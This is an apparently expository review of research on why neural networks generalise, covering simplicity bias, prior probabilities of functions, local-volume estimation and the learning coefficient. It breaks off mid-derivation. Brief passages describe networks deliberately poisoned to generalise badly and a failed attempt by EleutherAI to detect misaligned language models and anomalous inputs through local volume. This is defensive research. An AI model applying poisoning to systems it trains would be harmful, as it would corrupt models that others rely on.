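A two-input example shows how this produces a bias. The two outputs have correlation ρ, and each input's label is 1 when its output is positive. The probability that both labels are 1 is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). At ρ = 0, each of the four labellings has a probability of 25%. At ρ = 0.9, the two labellings that give both inputs the same label have a probability of about 43% each, and the other two about 7% each. Similar inputs usually have highly correlated outputs, so functions that give them the same label are more likely.

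The Gaussian process is exact for independent weights in the limit of infinite width. To check how well it approximates a network of finite width, Valle-Pérez and colleagues took ten images of handwritten digits and a network with two hidden layers of 784 units. They drew 10^7 labellings from the network and 10^7 from the matching Gaussian process, and the frequencies agreed closely. But ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings, so the check provides little evidence about labellings with a probability of, say, 10^(−100).

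Turning real-valued outputs into labels introduces another error. The probability of a particular pattern of signs has no simple formula when there are many inputs, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues approximated it with expectation propagation. On 1,000 inputs, its log-probabilities differed from those of another method by less than about 10%. For a log-probability of −500, a 10% difference is 50 nats, or a factor of about 5 × 10^21 in the probability. The approximation is therefore better for showing large trends than for estimating the odds between two similar functions.

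Valle-Pérez and colleagues used their estimates of P(S) to bound the test error. If training samples from the posterior, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, the expected test error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The bound is low when random weights are relatively likely to produce the training labels. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two classes, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. For the same number of CIFAR-10 images, also sorted into two classes, the bound was 48.5% and the error was 32.0%. The bound for digits implies that P(S) is about 10^(−620), which is too small to measure by sampling but far larger than the 10^(−3010) that each labelling would have if all were equally likely.

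These bounds depended on the assumed variance of the weights. After training with SGD, the variance was about a tenth of what Valle-Pérez and colleagues had assumed. When they used the measured variance, the bounds rose above 50%, which is no better than guessing. They suggested that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than the prior does.

The Gaussian process also leaves out feature learning. Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in their supplement that the correlations between hidden-layer outputs stay fixed during training in an infinitely wide network but change in a finite one. A finite network can therefore learn new internal representations of its inputs, which a calculation with a fixed K cannot capture.

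### Why common functions have short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces its string of outputs. (This K is a number, unlike the matrix above.) Valle-Pérez and colleagues apply a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and the constants a and b depend on the map and on the choice of K̃, but not on f.

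The bound comes from an idea in data compression. Anyone who knows the architecture and the initialisation distribution could, in principle, calculate P(f) for every function and assign the shortest codes to the most common ones. A function with probability 1 in 1,024 would then need a code of about 10 bits. A program containing that code and a description of the network could reproduce the function. So K(f) is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant for describing the network, which means a function that needs a long description cannot be common.

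In the supplementary material to their paper, Valle-Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for using the bound:

1. The map itself must be simple to describe compared with its typical outputs.
2. There must be many more inputs than outputs, which here means many more weight settings than functions.
3. The number of possible outputs must be large.
4. The map must be nonlinear.
5. The map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have a short description but look complex to any practical measure.

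They argue that neural networks meet the first four. Describing the network takes little information, while describing a typical Boolean function of n inputs takes 2^n bits. They consider the fifth the least understood and support it by noting that no function in their samples had both high probability and high complexity.

The evidence that a network is biased comes from the sampling. The bound does not prove bias, because it could hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each with probability 2^(−128).

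The bound sets only a maximum, so a simple function can still be rare. The supplement by Mingard and colleagues gives an example with five Boolean inputs, where the function's 32 outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. This function follows a simple rule, outputting 1 exactly when the last two bits are equal, but a ten-layer network never produced it in 10^8 random draws. Its probability is therefore probably below 3 × 10^(−8), though it could still be above the average of 2.3 × 10^(−10) across all functions of five inputs. The network also generalised poorly on this function when trained on 16 of the 32 inputs.

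Mingard and colleagues explain that functions far below the bound come from unusually simple weight settings. There are few such settings, so these functions together have little probability. The explanation assumes that the weights take discrete values. It also doesn't identify which simple functions are rare, so knowing that one of two rival behaviours is simpler isn't enough to predict which is more probable.

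### What stands in for Kolmogorov complexity

One objection to using K(f) is that no program can compute it for every string. K(f) also depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make any particular string simple. Changing the language alters K(f) by at most a constant that is the same for all strings, but that constant could exceed the length of a 128-bit string.

In practice, Valle-Pérez and colleagues use Lempel–Ziv complexity, which comes from a compression algorithm. They write the function as a string of 128 outputs, in the numerical order of the inputs. The algorithm reads the string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. The complexity is log₂ 128 = 7 times the number of patterns, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. The two constant strings have a complexity of 7 by definition.

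This measure has limits. It gives the digits of π a high complexity, depends on the order in which the inputs are listed, exaggerates differences among the most complex strings, and is coarse for short ones. Entropy is a cruder measure that depends only on the balance of zeros and ones, so 010101… gets the maximum score. Valle-Pérez and colleagues also measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean expression they could find for the function, and by the share of inputs whose label changes when one bit flips. All these measures correlated, and common functions were simple by each of them.

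The result is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of using Lempel–Ziv complexity, at least for Boolean functions. Mingard and colleagues knew of no similar comparison of measures for image datasets. The usual measure for those is the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images with a differently labelled point nearby. Its value depends on what distance counts as nearby.

None of these limits affects the estimates of P(f) itself, which need no measure of complexity.

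### Weakening the bias on purpose

Random networks and trained networks could both favour simple functions without one preference explaining the other. Mingard and colleagues tested the connection by changing the prior and checking whether test error changed too. They used networks with the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and drew the weights from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was σ_w divided by the square root of the layer's width.

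When σ_w is small, the network is in an ordered regime, where different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, while a large σ_w puts it in a chaotic regime, where even similar inputs drift apart. Without added constants, the boundary is at σ_w = 1. In the limit of infinite width, depth and σ_w, the outputs on different inputs are uncorrelated, so every labelling is equally likely, as in the ρ = 0 case of the two-input example.

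Mingard and colleagues sampled the weights of a ten-layer network 10^8 times for the seven-input Boolean task, at values of σ_w from 1 to 8. The simplicity bias weakened as σ_w increased, but at σ_w = 8 they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

Even this bias is too weak to make simple functions more likely overall, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−α)K). At α = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. At α = 0.9, a single function of complexity 100 is about 5 × 10^21 times less likely than one of complexity 20, but the total probability of all functions of complexity 100 is 256 times that of all functions of complexity 20. In the experiment, the distribution over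 complexity was nearly flat at σ_w = 1, and complex functions had most of the probability at σ_w = 8.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 had much higher test error than those with σ_w = 1 and usually learned functions more complex than the target. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Test error also rose with σ_w and depth in larger networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

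This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but changing σ_w also changes where training starts. ReLU networks are a useful control because their P(f) hardly depends on σ_w. When they were trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, their test error hardly depended on σ_w either, as P(f) would predict. With squared error, however, a large σ_w made them generalise badly even though P(f) barely changed. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to solutions that separate the classes by a smaller margin. The scale of the initial weights can therefore affect what a network learns in ways that P(f) does not capture.

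### Zipf's law and what it leaves open

Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports Zipf's law in many more systems, including fully connected and convolutional networks, a transformer and a graph network. These results come from joint work that was unpublished at the time. For each system, 10^8 random draws produced labellings of 20 or 100 inputs. With 20 inputs there are only about a million possible labellings, so the draws could cover them all. Apart from the first few ranks, the law held almost to the end of the ranking. This is better support for the law than the extrapolation across 39 orders of magnitude, though on a much smaller set of functions.

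Zipf's law is consistent with the flat distribution over complexity. If there are about 2^K functions of complexity up to K, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K. If its probability is about 2^(−K), probability times rank is roughly constant, as Zipf's law states. For the seven-input functions, the law implies that the 2^64 most common ones, about 5 × 10^(−20) of the total, together have half of the probability.

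But the curve doesn't show which functions are common, so it can't be used to predict which of two behaviours will appear. Mingard shows that a Gaussian process also follows Zipf's law when every pair of inputs has the same, sufficiently high correlation. This prior is useless for learning because it contains no information about how the inputs differ. Different architectures also rank the same functions in different orders.

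Mingard does prove that a flatter curve is harmful. Suppose P(f) is proportional to 1/rank^α, a Bayesian learner sees a fraction q of all the inputs, and the functions are ranked in the most helpful order possible, by similarity to the target. When α is below 1, the test error on the remaining inputs still can't fall below the value of ε that solves

ln(1/ε − 1) = α · ln(1/((1 − q)ε) − 1),

however large the number of inputs. With half the inputs used for training, the minimum error is 29% at α = 0.5, but only about 0.2% at α = 0.9. At α = 1 it is zero. A steeper curve than Zipf's law has a different cost: when the learner allows for some wrong labels, it can underfit many possible targets.

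Some learning systems have flatter curves. In ten-layer tanh networks on handwritten digits, α fell towards zero as σ_w increased, and test accuracy also fell. Perceptrons, which have no hidden layers, also had flatter curves on Boolean inputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue informally that Gaussian kernels have too little bias when the inputs have many dimensions. These kernels favour functions that are smooth over some distance λ, but allow points further apart to have unrelated labels. With λ = ½, a ten-dimensional unit cube contains 2^10 = 1,024 regions of that width. Each can take either label, so even the favoured functions have probabilities of only about 2^(−1024).

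Mingard's explanation of Zipf's law covers kernel methods, including infinitely wide networks. For networks of ordinary width, the law has been observed but not yet explained.

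## Estimating the volume around one trained network

Counting random draws gives P(f) only for small tasks, and the Gaussian-process approximation gives it only for very wide networks. For an ordinary network with thousands or millions of weights, one can start from the trained weights, measure how far they can move before the network's behaviour changes, and add up the prior probability of the weight settings within that distance. The total is the network's local volume. It is only part of P(f), because it leaves out any other regions of parameter space that produce the same behaviour.

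### The procedure

Huang and colleagues used an early form of the method to compare good and bad solutions, and Scherlis and Belrose developed it further. The steps are:

1. Choose a trained network as the anchor, a set of inputs and a threshold, such as an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the anchor's outputs.
2. Draw a random direction in parameter space, with every direction equally likely.
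3. Move the weights along that direction and find the distance at which the divergence reaches the threshold, using a binary search.
4. Integrate the prior along the ray from the anchor to that distance.
5. Repeat for many directions, average the results and multiply by the surface area of a unit sphere.

For n weights, an anchor w₀ and k random directions u₁, …, u_k, the estimate is

(A/k) · Σᵢ ∫₀^(rᵢ) ρ(w₀ + t·uᵢ) t^(n−1) dt,

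where A is the surface area of the unit sphere, rᵢ is the distance found along direction uᵢ, and ρ is the prior density. The factor t^(n−1) appears because rays spread out as they leave the anchor, so the far part of each ray represents much more volume than the near part. If ρ is constant, the integral is proportional to rᵢ^n.

The method measures a star domain, a set that contains the straight line from the anchor to each of its points. In the a·b example, the weights with slopes between 0.8 and 1.2 form two infinite curved strips. Straight lines from the anchor (1, 1) that stay inside their strip reach only the part with a between about 0.30 and 2.67, which has an area of 0.68. That figure comes from a formula in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, which also shows that the area is the same from any other anchor with slope 1, such as (10, 0.1).

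In most networks, rescaling two layers changes the volume of a star domain. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so it multiplies this volume by α^(n₁−n₂), as it does for any other region. The volume stays the same in the a·b example only because each layer has one weight, so n₁ = n₂. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem with filter normalisation, which measures each step relative to the size of the weights in its part of the network. Scherlis and Belrose use a normal prior, which keeps the volume finite but gives different results for rescaled copies of the same network.

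### Why the estimate is nearly always too small

The estimator is unbiased because its average over all possible directions equals the volume of the star domain. But when the network has many weights, the estimate from any feasible number of directions is nearly always far too small.

An ellipsoid shows why. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid centred on the anchor, with semi-axes R₁, …, R_n, and ignore the prior. The volume is proportional to the product of the semi-axes, which is the nth power of their geometric mean. Along a unit vector u, the distance r to the boundary satisfies

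1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + … + u_n²/R_n².

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is spread almost evenly over the axes, so r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes. The short axes dominate this mean, which is never larger than the geometric mean of the squared semi-axes.

Suppose a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid has 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10. The geometric mean of these lengths is √10, or about 3.16, but the distance from the center to the surface along a typical direction is about 1.41. An estimate based on typical directions is therefore too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^1000, or about 10^352. Drawing more directions does not help, because nearly all the volume lies in directions with about 99% of their squared length along the long axes, and the chance of drawing such a direction at random is about 10^(−352).

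Scherlis and Belrose expect a few unusually flat directions to make the problem worse in real networks. The estimates from individual directions differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude, so the largest one accounts for almost all of the average.

Large overestimates are very unlikely. The estimator is unbiased and never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability of overestimating the volume by at least m orders of magnitude is at most 10^(−m). This makes the estimate a reliable lower bound on the volume of the star domain, as long as the binary search finds the first point on each ray where the divergence crosses the threshold.

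### Looking harder in the flat directions

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. They multiply each random unit vector u by a matrix P with determinant 1, measure the distance r along v = Pu, and, with a flat prior, average r^n/|v|^n instead of r^n. The estimator is still unbiased. In the ellipsoid example, the best P multiplies the coordinates along the long axes by √10 and divides the others by √10. In the rescaled coordinates, the ellipsoid is a sphere, so every direction gives the exact volume.

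The matrix P is called a preconditioner. When the cost function is quadratic, the ideal preconditioner is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian, but the Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10^12 entries. The optimiser Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, called the second moment, and uses it to set the size of its steps. Scherlis and Belrose use these averages to approximate the diagonal of the Hessian, so they need only one number per weight, which training has already computed.

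On the smallest network they tested, Adam's second moments worked about as well as the exact diagonal, and both gave much larger estimates than no preconditioner. To their surprise, the full Hessian barely helped. They suggest that the flattest directions at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the region's longest directions.

Because large overestimates are so unlikely, Scherlis and Belrose treat the preconditioner that gives the largest estimate as the most accurate. This is sound for a single network, but it does not guarantee that the estimates will rank two networks correctly. For example, a sphere of radius √10 has the same volume as the ellipsoid above, but the plain estimator would be exactly right for the sphere and 352 orders of magnitude too low for the ellipsoid. A preconditioner can also suit one network better than another, so Scherlis and Belrose report plain estimates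 alongside the preconditioned ones.

### Results for three networks

Scherlis and Belrose measured local volume in three networks of very different sizes. The table lists the held-out inputs they used for their main measurements.

| Network | Weights | Training data | Inputs for the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 4,810 | Handwritten digits | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto variant, an image classifier | 3.4 million | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 images |
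| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | Text | 20 passages (10,926 tokens) |

They trained the ConvNeXt network both normally and with poisoning. Huang and colleagues had earlier used poisoning on photographs of house numbers, a larger problem than their two-class one. They trained on the standard images and, for the poisoned network, rewarded wrong answers on a further 531,000. The normal network scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%, though both fitted the training images perfectly. The regions around the good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those around the poisoned ones. In a network with 270,000 weights, a radius about 9% larger in every direction produces that difference.

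Scherlis and Belrose also found that the poisoned network had the smaller local volume at the end of training, with or without the preconditioner. The difference remained when they measured the KL divergence on the ordinary training images, where the two networks perform almost identically. Local volume can therefore reveal a difference between two networks without inputs on which they disagree.

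Early in training, however, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison sets also diverged. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the poison term at first slows learning on all the data, and only later leads the network to overfit. Local volume usually shrinks as a network learns, so a large volume may only mean that the network hasn't learned much. Comparing the volumes of two networks is informative only if both fit the training data equally well.

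For Pythia 31M, local volume fell quickly at first and then declined smoothly for the rest of training. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from the initialisation distribution would land within 0.01 nats of the trained model with a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8). Dividing the exponent, 360 million, by the 31 million weights gives about 12 decimal digits per weight. There are three reasons not to conclude from this average that each weight must be right to 12 digits.

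First, the estimate is a lower bound on the volume, so 12 is an upper bound on the number of digits, and nobody knows how much lower the true number is.

The estimate depends on both how precise the weights have to be and how far they are from the centre of the prior, because the normal prior has thin tails. Its density five standard deviations from zero is lower than at zero by a factor of about 10^5.4, so a weight that far out adds more than five digits to the estimate even if its exact value hardly matters. If the typical trained weight were about 7.3 standard deviations from zero, distance alone would account for all 12 digits.

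The estimated volume also depends on the threshold. For Pythia, it grew roughly as the threshold to the power n/2, as it would for a quadratic loss, where n is the number of weights. Tightening the threshold by a factor of 100 would therefore shrink the volume by a factor of 10 per weight, adding about 31 million zeros after the decimal point.

### Local volume as a description length

Local volume also measures how many bits it takes to describe what a network does. This follows from the bits-back argument, which Scherlis and Belrose take from a 1993 paper by Hinton and Van Camp.

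In the integer example, suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver to use slope 0, and both know that the 25 settings of the weights are equally likely. Naming one setting takes log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. But nine settings have slope 0, and the sender can choose among them to convey log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of an unrelated message. Once the receiver knows the slope, they can work out which nine settings were available and read the extra message from the sender's choice. Communicating the slope therefore takes 4.64 − 3.17 = 1.47 bits. This equals log₂(25/9), which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the slope's prior probability. Slope 1 has only two settings, so communicating it takes 3.64 bits.

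The same argument applies to a region of continuous weights. If the sender picks weights from the prior restricted to a region with prior probability μ₀, describing the network takes log₂(1/μ₀) bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the network and to encode the training data with its help. If two networks encode the training data equally well, the one with the larger local volume has the shorter description and should generalise better. Scherlis and Belrose tested this prediction with the poisoned network.

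Because the volume estimate is a lower bound, the description length is an upper bound, and for Pythia it's a loose one. A probability of 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8) corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes, which is more than the roughly 124 megabytes needed to send all 31 million weights as 32-bit numbers.

### Tests that local volume failed

EleutherAI later tested whether local volume predicts how different architectures learn. They started from *Neural Redshift*, a 2024 paper by Teney and colleagues, which found that even simple networks with random weights produce functions of some levels of complexity much more often than others. EleutherAI expected more layers or larger weights to produce more complex functions, and therefore smaller local volumes.

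The experiments varied the number of additional layers from one to five, used five nonlinear functions, and scaled the weights by factors from about 0.3 to 3.2. For each setting, the local volumes of 100 untrained networks were measured. Neither depth nor weight scale had the expected effect.

EleutherAI also trained networks on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. Some networks grok, meaning they fit the training examples early but only much later start to answer new ones correctly. Networks with ReLU had similar local volumes to networks with GELU, a smoother function, yet more of the GELU networks grokked. Final local volume did not correlate well with whether a network learned the task.

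These results count against using estimated local volume as a general measure of complexity or to predict which architecture will learn a task. EleutherAI concluded that no single number is likely to capture a network's inductive bias. The results don't refute the volume hypothesis, which compares regions within one architecture. The tests may also have missed a real relation, because the estimator's error depends on the shape of the region and can vary between architectures.

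In a second follow-up, EleutherAI tried to use local volume to detect unwanted behaviour. They compared aligned language models with models that other researchers had trained to be misaligned. Adding random noise to the models' internal activations separated the two groups well, but adding it to the weights, as local volume requires, separated them poorly. On average, the misaligned models changed slightly less than the aligned ones, the opposite of what EleutherAI had expected.

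EleutherAI also tested whether local volume could pick out anomalous inputs. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen anomalous input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating a small local volume as suspicious scored 0.38, while the best method based on activations scored 0.76. EleutherAI said it had no plans to continue this line of research.

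### More data, smaller volumes

A poisoned network must give right answers on the training set and wrong answers on many extra examples. Its volume might be small because it meets more constraints, whether or not they are harmful. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tests this by adding correctly labelled examples instead of poisoned ones. The experiments measure the region where the training loss is below 0.1, using plain volume, filter normalisation and 500 random directions per network.

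Extra examples with correct labels also made the volume smaller, but the same number with wrong labels reduced it much more. On handwritten digits, wrong labels amounting to about 3% of the training set made a noticeable difference. More constraints alone therefore don't explain the poisoning result, which is consistent with many small regions generalising badly and a few generalising well.

The comparison with more data also shows that networks in larger regions don't always generalise better. One set of networks was trained on 60 handwritten digits and another on all 60,000, and both sets fit the 60 digits. In the loss landscape of those 60 digits, the networks trained on just 60 had much larger volumes but scored 67.5% on test images, compared with 97.7% for the others. The better solutions occupy much less space in that landscape, which would explain why training on the small dataset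 doesn't find them.

The same pattern held at every dataset size in four image-classification tasks. For a given dataset, the solutions found by training on it had more volume than those found by training on bigger datasets. As the data grew, the solutions from smaller datasets stopped fitting, and training settled in regions that had previously been comparatively small.

On these tasks, the largest distance found in any direction was roughly proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. For a fully connected network on handwritten digits, α was −0.18, so 1,000 times as much data reduces the distance to about 28% of what it was. In a network with 235,000 weights, that reduces the estimated volume by about 130,000 orders of magnitude. For the same trained networks, α was −0.26 with a stricter loss threshold and −0.09 without filter normalisation. The distance still falls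 with more data in both cases, but the exponent depends heavily on the method of measurement.

Modular arithmetic and a two-dimensional spiral of points broke the pattern. On these tasks, training on the larger datasets sometimes found smaller regions than training on even more data did. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* suggests that the small regions could still have more total volume if there are enough of them, but the estimator measures one region at a time and can't check this. Without an independent count of the regions, the volume hypothesis would fit either result. The differences were also no larger than the variation between random seeds, so these two tasks give only weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

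Grokking is harder to reconcile with the idea that better solutions have larger volumes. When training on modular arithmetic continued from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while volume steadily shrank. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* calls this consistent with the volume hypothesis, because training found the larger region first. That explains why the poor solution came early, but not why training then moved to a smaller region at nearly the same loss. However, the volume measurement ignores the prior. The optimiser in these experiments applies weight decay by default, so a full comparison should also count any gain in prior density as the weights shrink.

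Among networks trained on the same dataset, those with larger volumes tended to have better test accuracy. Training with small batches gave larger regions and better accuracy than training with large batches, as did using an optimiser designed to seek flat regions. Volume can therefore help compare networks trained on the same data, but it is little help in comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

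### How to tell that an estimate has failed

Several warning signs show up in the measurements themselves.

| Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The preconditioned estimate is smaller than the plain one | The preconditioner doesn't suit the region |
| Results from individual directions differ by many orders of magnitude | The average depends on the largest draw and is only a lower bound |
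| The estimate keeps rising as the number of directions grows | The sample still lacks the flattest directions |
| Volume collapses suddenly at a very small threshold | The binary search has run out of numerical precision |
| Different networks have exactly the same volume | The search for the boundary is too coarse |
| Two networks change places when the threshold or random seed changes | The difference is within the error of the method |

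Scherlis and Belrose found that the preconditioner failed on Pythia at thresholds of 10 nats or more, and on the ConvNeXt networks at somewhat lower thresholds. At 10^(−6) nats, the poisoned network's estimated volume dropped sharply because the binary search no longer converged. Using only that threshold would have greatly overstated the effect of poisoning.

Some of these problems affect absolute volume estimates more than comparisons between networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found larger volumes with 500 directions than with 50, but the main trends were the same. Its estimates for the spiral task were less stable, and changing the loss threshold could change which network had the larger region.

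An estimate can pass all these checks and still be far too low. In the ellipsoid example, 100 ordinary directions would give fairly similar distances, all of them too short, with no sign that the estimate was 352 orders of magnitude too low. A useful test is to run the estimator on an ellipsoid of known volume with as many dimensions as the network and a similar spread of curvatures. For real networks, there is no known volume to compare with. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that a slower method based on SGLD could provide one, and say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

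## Measuring how volume shrinks as the fit tightens: the learning coefficient

Estimates of a network's local volume can be hundreds of orders of magnitude too low, and they change with the threshold. The learning coefficient λ measures only how fast the volume shrinks as the threshold tightens, not how large the volume is.

### The volume law

From here on, n is the number of training examples and d the number of weights. L(w) is the average loss per example over the source of the data, and Lₙ(w) is the average over the training set. For a minimum w\*, let V(ε) be the prior probability of the nearby weights whose loss L(w) is within ε of L(w\*). Watanabe proved that, for a broad class of models, as ε approaches zero,

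V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive integer. When m is 1, making the fit ten times tighter shrinks the volume by a factor of 10^λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) also describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error, because halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ.

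Three cases show how the law works. Assume in each that the prior is uniform near the minimum.

With one weight and a loss of w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

With d weights and a loss of ½(κ₁w₁² + … + κ_d w_d²), where every curvature κ is positive, the region is an ellipsoid. Each semi-axis is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Such a minimum is called regular. The curvatures change c but not λ.

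The network that outputs a·b·x has a loss proportional to a²b² when the correct slope is 0. On the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the region is a cross along the two axes, with an area of exactly

4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε).

The logarithmic term eventually dominates, so m = 2 and λ = 1/2, which is less than d/2 = 1. Tightening ε from 10^(−4) to 10^(−6) shrinks the area by a factor of about 7, compared with 100 for a regular minimum with two weights.

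If the correct slope is 1 instead, the loss is (ab − 1)², and λ is again 1/2 but m is 1. The areas for the two slopes therefore scale with ε in the same way except for a logarithmic factor. When a and b each range from −10 to 10, the region for slope 0 has 2.2 times the area of the region for slope 1 at ε = 10^(−4), and 3.2 times at ε = 10^(−8).

λ has a simple formula when the loss is a product of even powers of the weights. Suppose the loss is w₁^(2k₁)·w₂^(2k₂)·…, and the prior density is proportional to |w₁|^(h₁)·|w₂|^(h₂)·… near zero. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of weights that attain that minimum. Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable changes of coordinates put any analytic loss (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) into this form, piece by piece. This is why the volume law holds so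 widely, but finding the right coordinates for a real network is usually intractable.

Watanabe formally defines λ and m using the function ζ(z), the integral of (L(w) − L(w\*))^z over the prior. Its largest pole, the largest z at which it becomes infinite, is −λ, and m is the order of that pole. For w² with a uniform prior from −1 to 1, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1), which has a pole at −1/2. For a²b² on the square, ζ(z) = 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2.

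### Why curvature is not enough

For a regular minimum, the Hessian gives both the exponent and the constant, since the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2)/√(det H). A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the formula infinite. An obvious fix is to use half the number of nonzero eigenvalues as the exponent. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) prove in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that a count of this kind is correct if the number of directions that affect the outputs to first order stays constant around the solution. This condition holds for slope 1 in the a·b example, where one direction changes the slope and the other doesn't.

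It fails for slope 0. Every loss in this table has a zero Hessian at the origin, so the repaired formula gives 0 for all of them.

| Loss near a = b = 0 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| a⁴ + b⁴ | 1/2 | 1 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | 1/4 | 1 |
| a⁴b⁴ | 1/4 | 2 |

The Hessian's eigenvalues are zero both in directions where the loss rises more slowly than quadratically and in directions where it doesn't rise at all. The learning coefficient λ differs between these cases. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per direction, a direction with a quadratic rise adds 1/2 to λ, one with a fourth-power rise adds 1/4, and one with no rise adds nothing. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* argued that degeneracy was not a major obstacle to using the Hessian. Lau and colleagues reply that this is true only for a very benign kind of degeneracy.

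Estimating local volume with random rays doesn't solve the problem either, because the loss rises quadratically along almost every ray. The distance to the boundary is therefore proportional to √ε, and the estimated volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) whatever the true λ. Scherlis and Belrose found roughly this exponent for Pythia 31M, but their method would probably have produced it even if the minimum were highly degenerate.

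### What changes λ and what doesn't

A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor that varies from place to place but stays between two positive constants. It therefore changes V(ε) by at most a constant factor, which can affect c but not λ or m. Lau and colleagues stress that this invariance holds only in the limit as ε goes to 0, because the volume at any fixed ε does change. Rescaling a ReLU network is a change of this kind. In the a·b example, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have λ = 1/2, although the largest curvature is about 50 times as large at the second point.

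The substitution w = u² is smooth, but its inverse is not smooth at zero. The substitution turns the loss w² into u⁴, and with a uniform prior on u, λ drops from 1/2 to 1/4. If we transform the prior along with the coordinates, as Kristiadi and colleagues require, a uniform prior on w becomes a density proportional to |u|. The formula for powers then gives λ = (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, as before.

A prior that is zero at the solution also changes λ. With a loss of w² and a prior density proportional to |w|, the probability of landing within √ε of zero is proportional to ε, so λ rises from 1/2 to 1. Any smooth prior that is positive at the solution gives the same λ as a uniform one, so the width of the initialisation distribution doesn't affect λ.

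This robustness also means that λ can fail to reflect a strong preference between solutions. Slopes 1 and 2 in the a·b example both have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, yet the odds between them ranged from 1.05:1 to 76:1, depending on the prior. That preference comes entirely from the constant c, which λ does not include.

### A coefficient for one trained network

Watanabe's coefficient covers the whole parameter space and equals the smallest value at any best-fitting point. Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient, which applies the same volume law inside a ball around one solution w\*. The solution must have the lowest loss in the ball, so the definition doesn't cover saddle points, where training can also stall.

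The coefficient can depend on the size of the ball. For example, suppose the loss is a²b⁴ and the solution is (0, 0.1). In a ball of radius 0.05, only a² affects the coefficient, so λ = 1/2. A ball of radius 0.2 also contains part of the line b = 0, where the loss rises as b⁴, so λ falls to 1/4. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that, in general, the coefficient of a region is the smallest local value inside it. For their main results, Lau and colleagues therefore assume that no other minimum in the ball is more degenerate than w\*.

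### Estimating it with a sampler

The estimator measures how much higher the loss is at weights sampled around the solution than at the solution itself. The samples come from a tempered posterior, whose density is proportional to ρ(w)·e^(−nβLₙ(w)). The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the data influence this distribution, with β = 1 giving the ordinary posterior and β = 0 the prior.

Let Z(β) be the integral of that expression over the region. When nβ is large, the integral comes mostly from weights whose excess loss is around 1/(nβ), and their volume is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). Ignoring constants and the multiplicity,

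−ln Z(β) ≈ nβLₙ(w\*) + λ ln(nβ).

At β = 1 the left side is the free energy, which the next section uses to rank solutions. Differentiating the left side by β gives the average of nLₙ(w) under the tempered posterior, an identity that Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, derives in one line. Differentiating the right side gives nLₙ(w\*) + λ/β. Setting them equal leads to the estimator:

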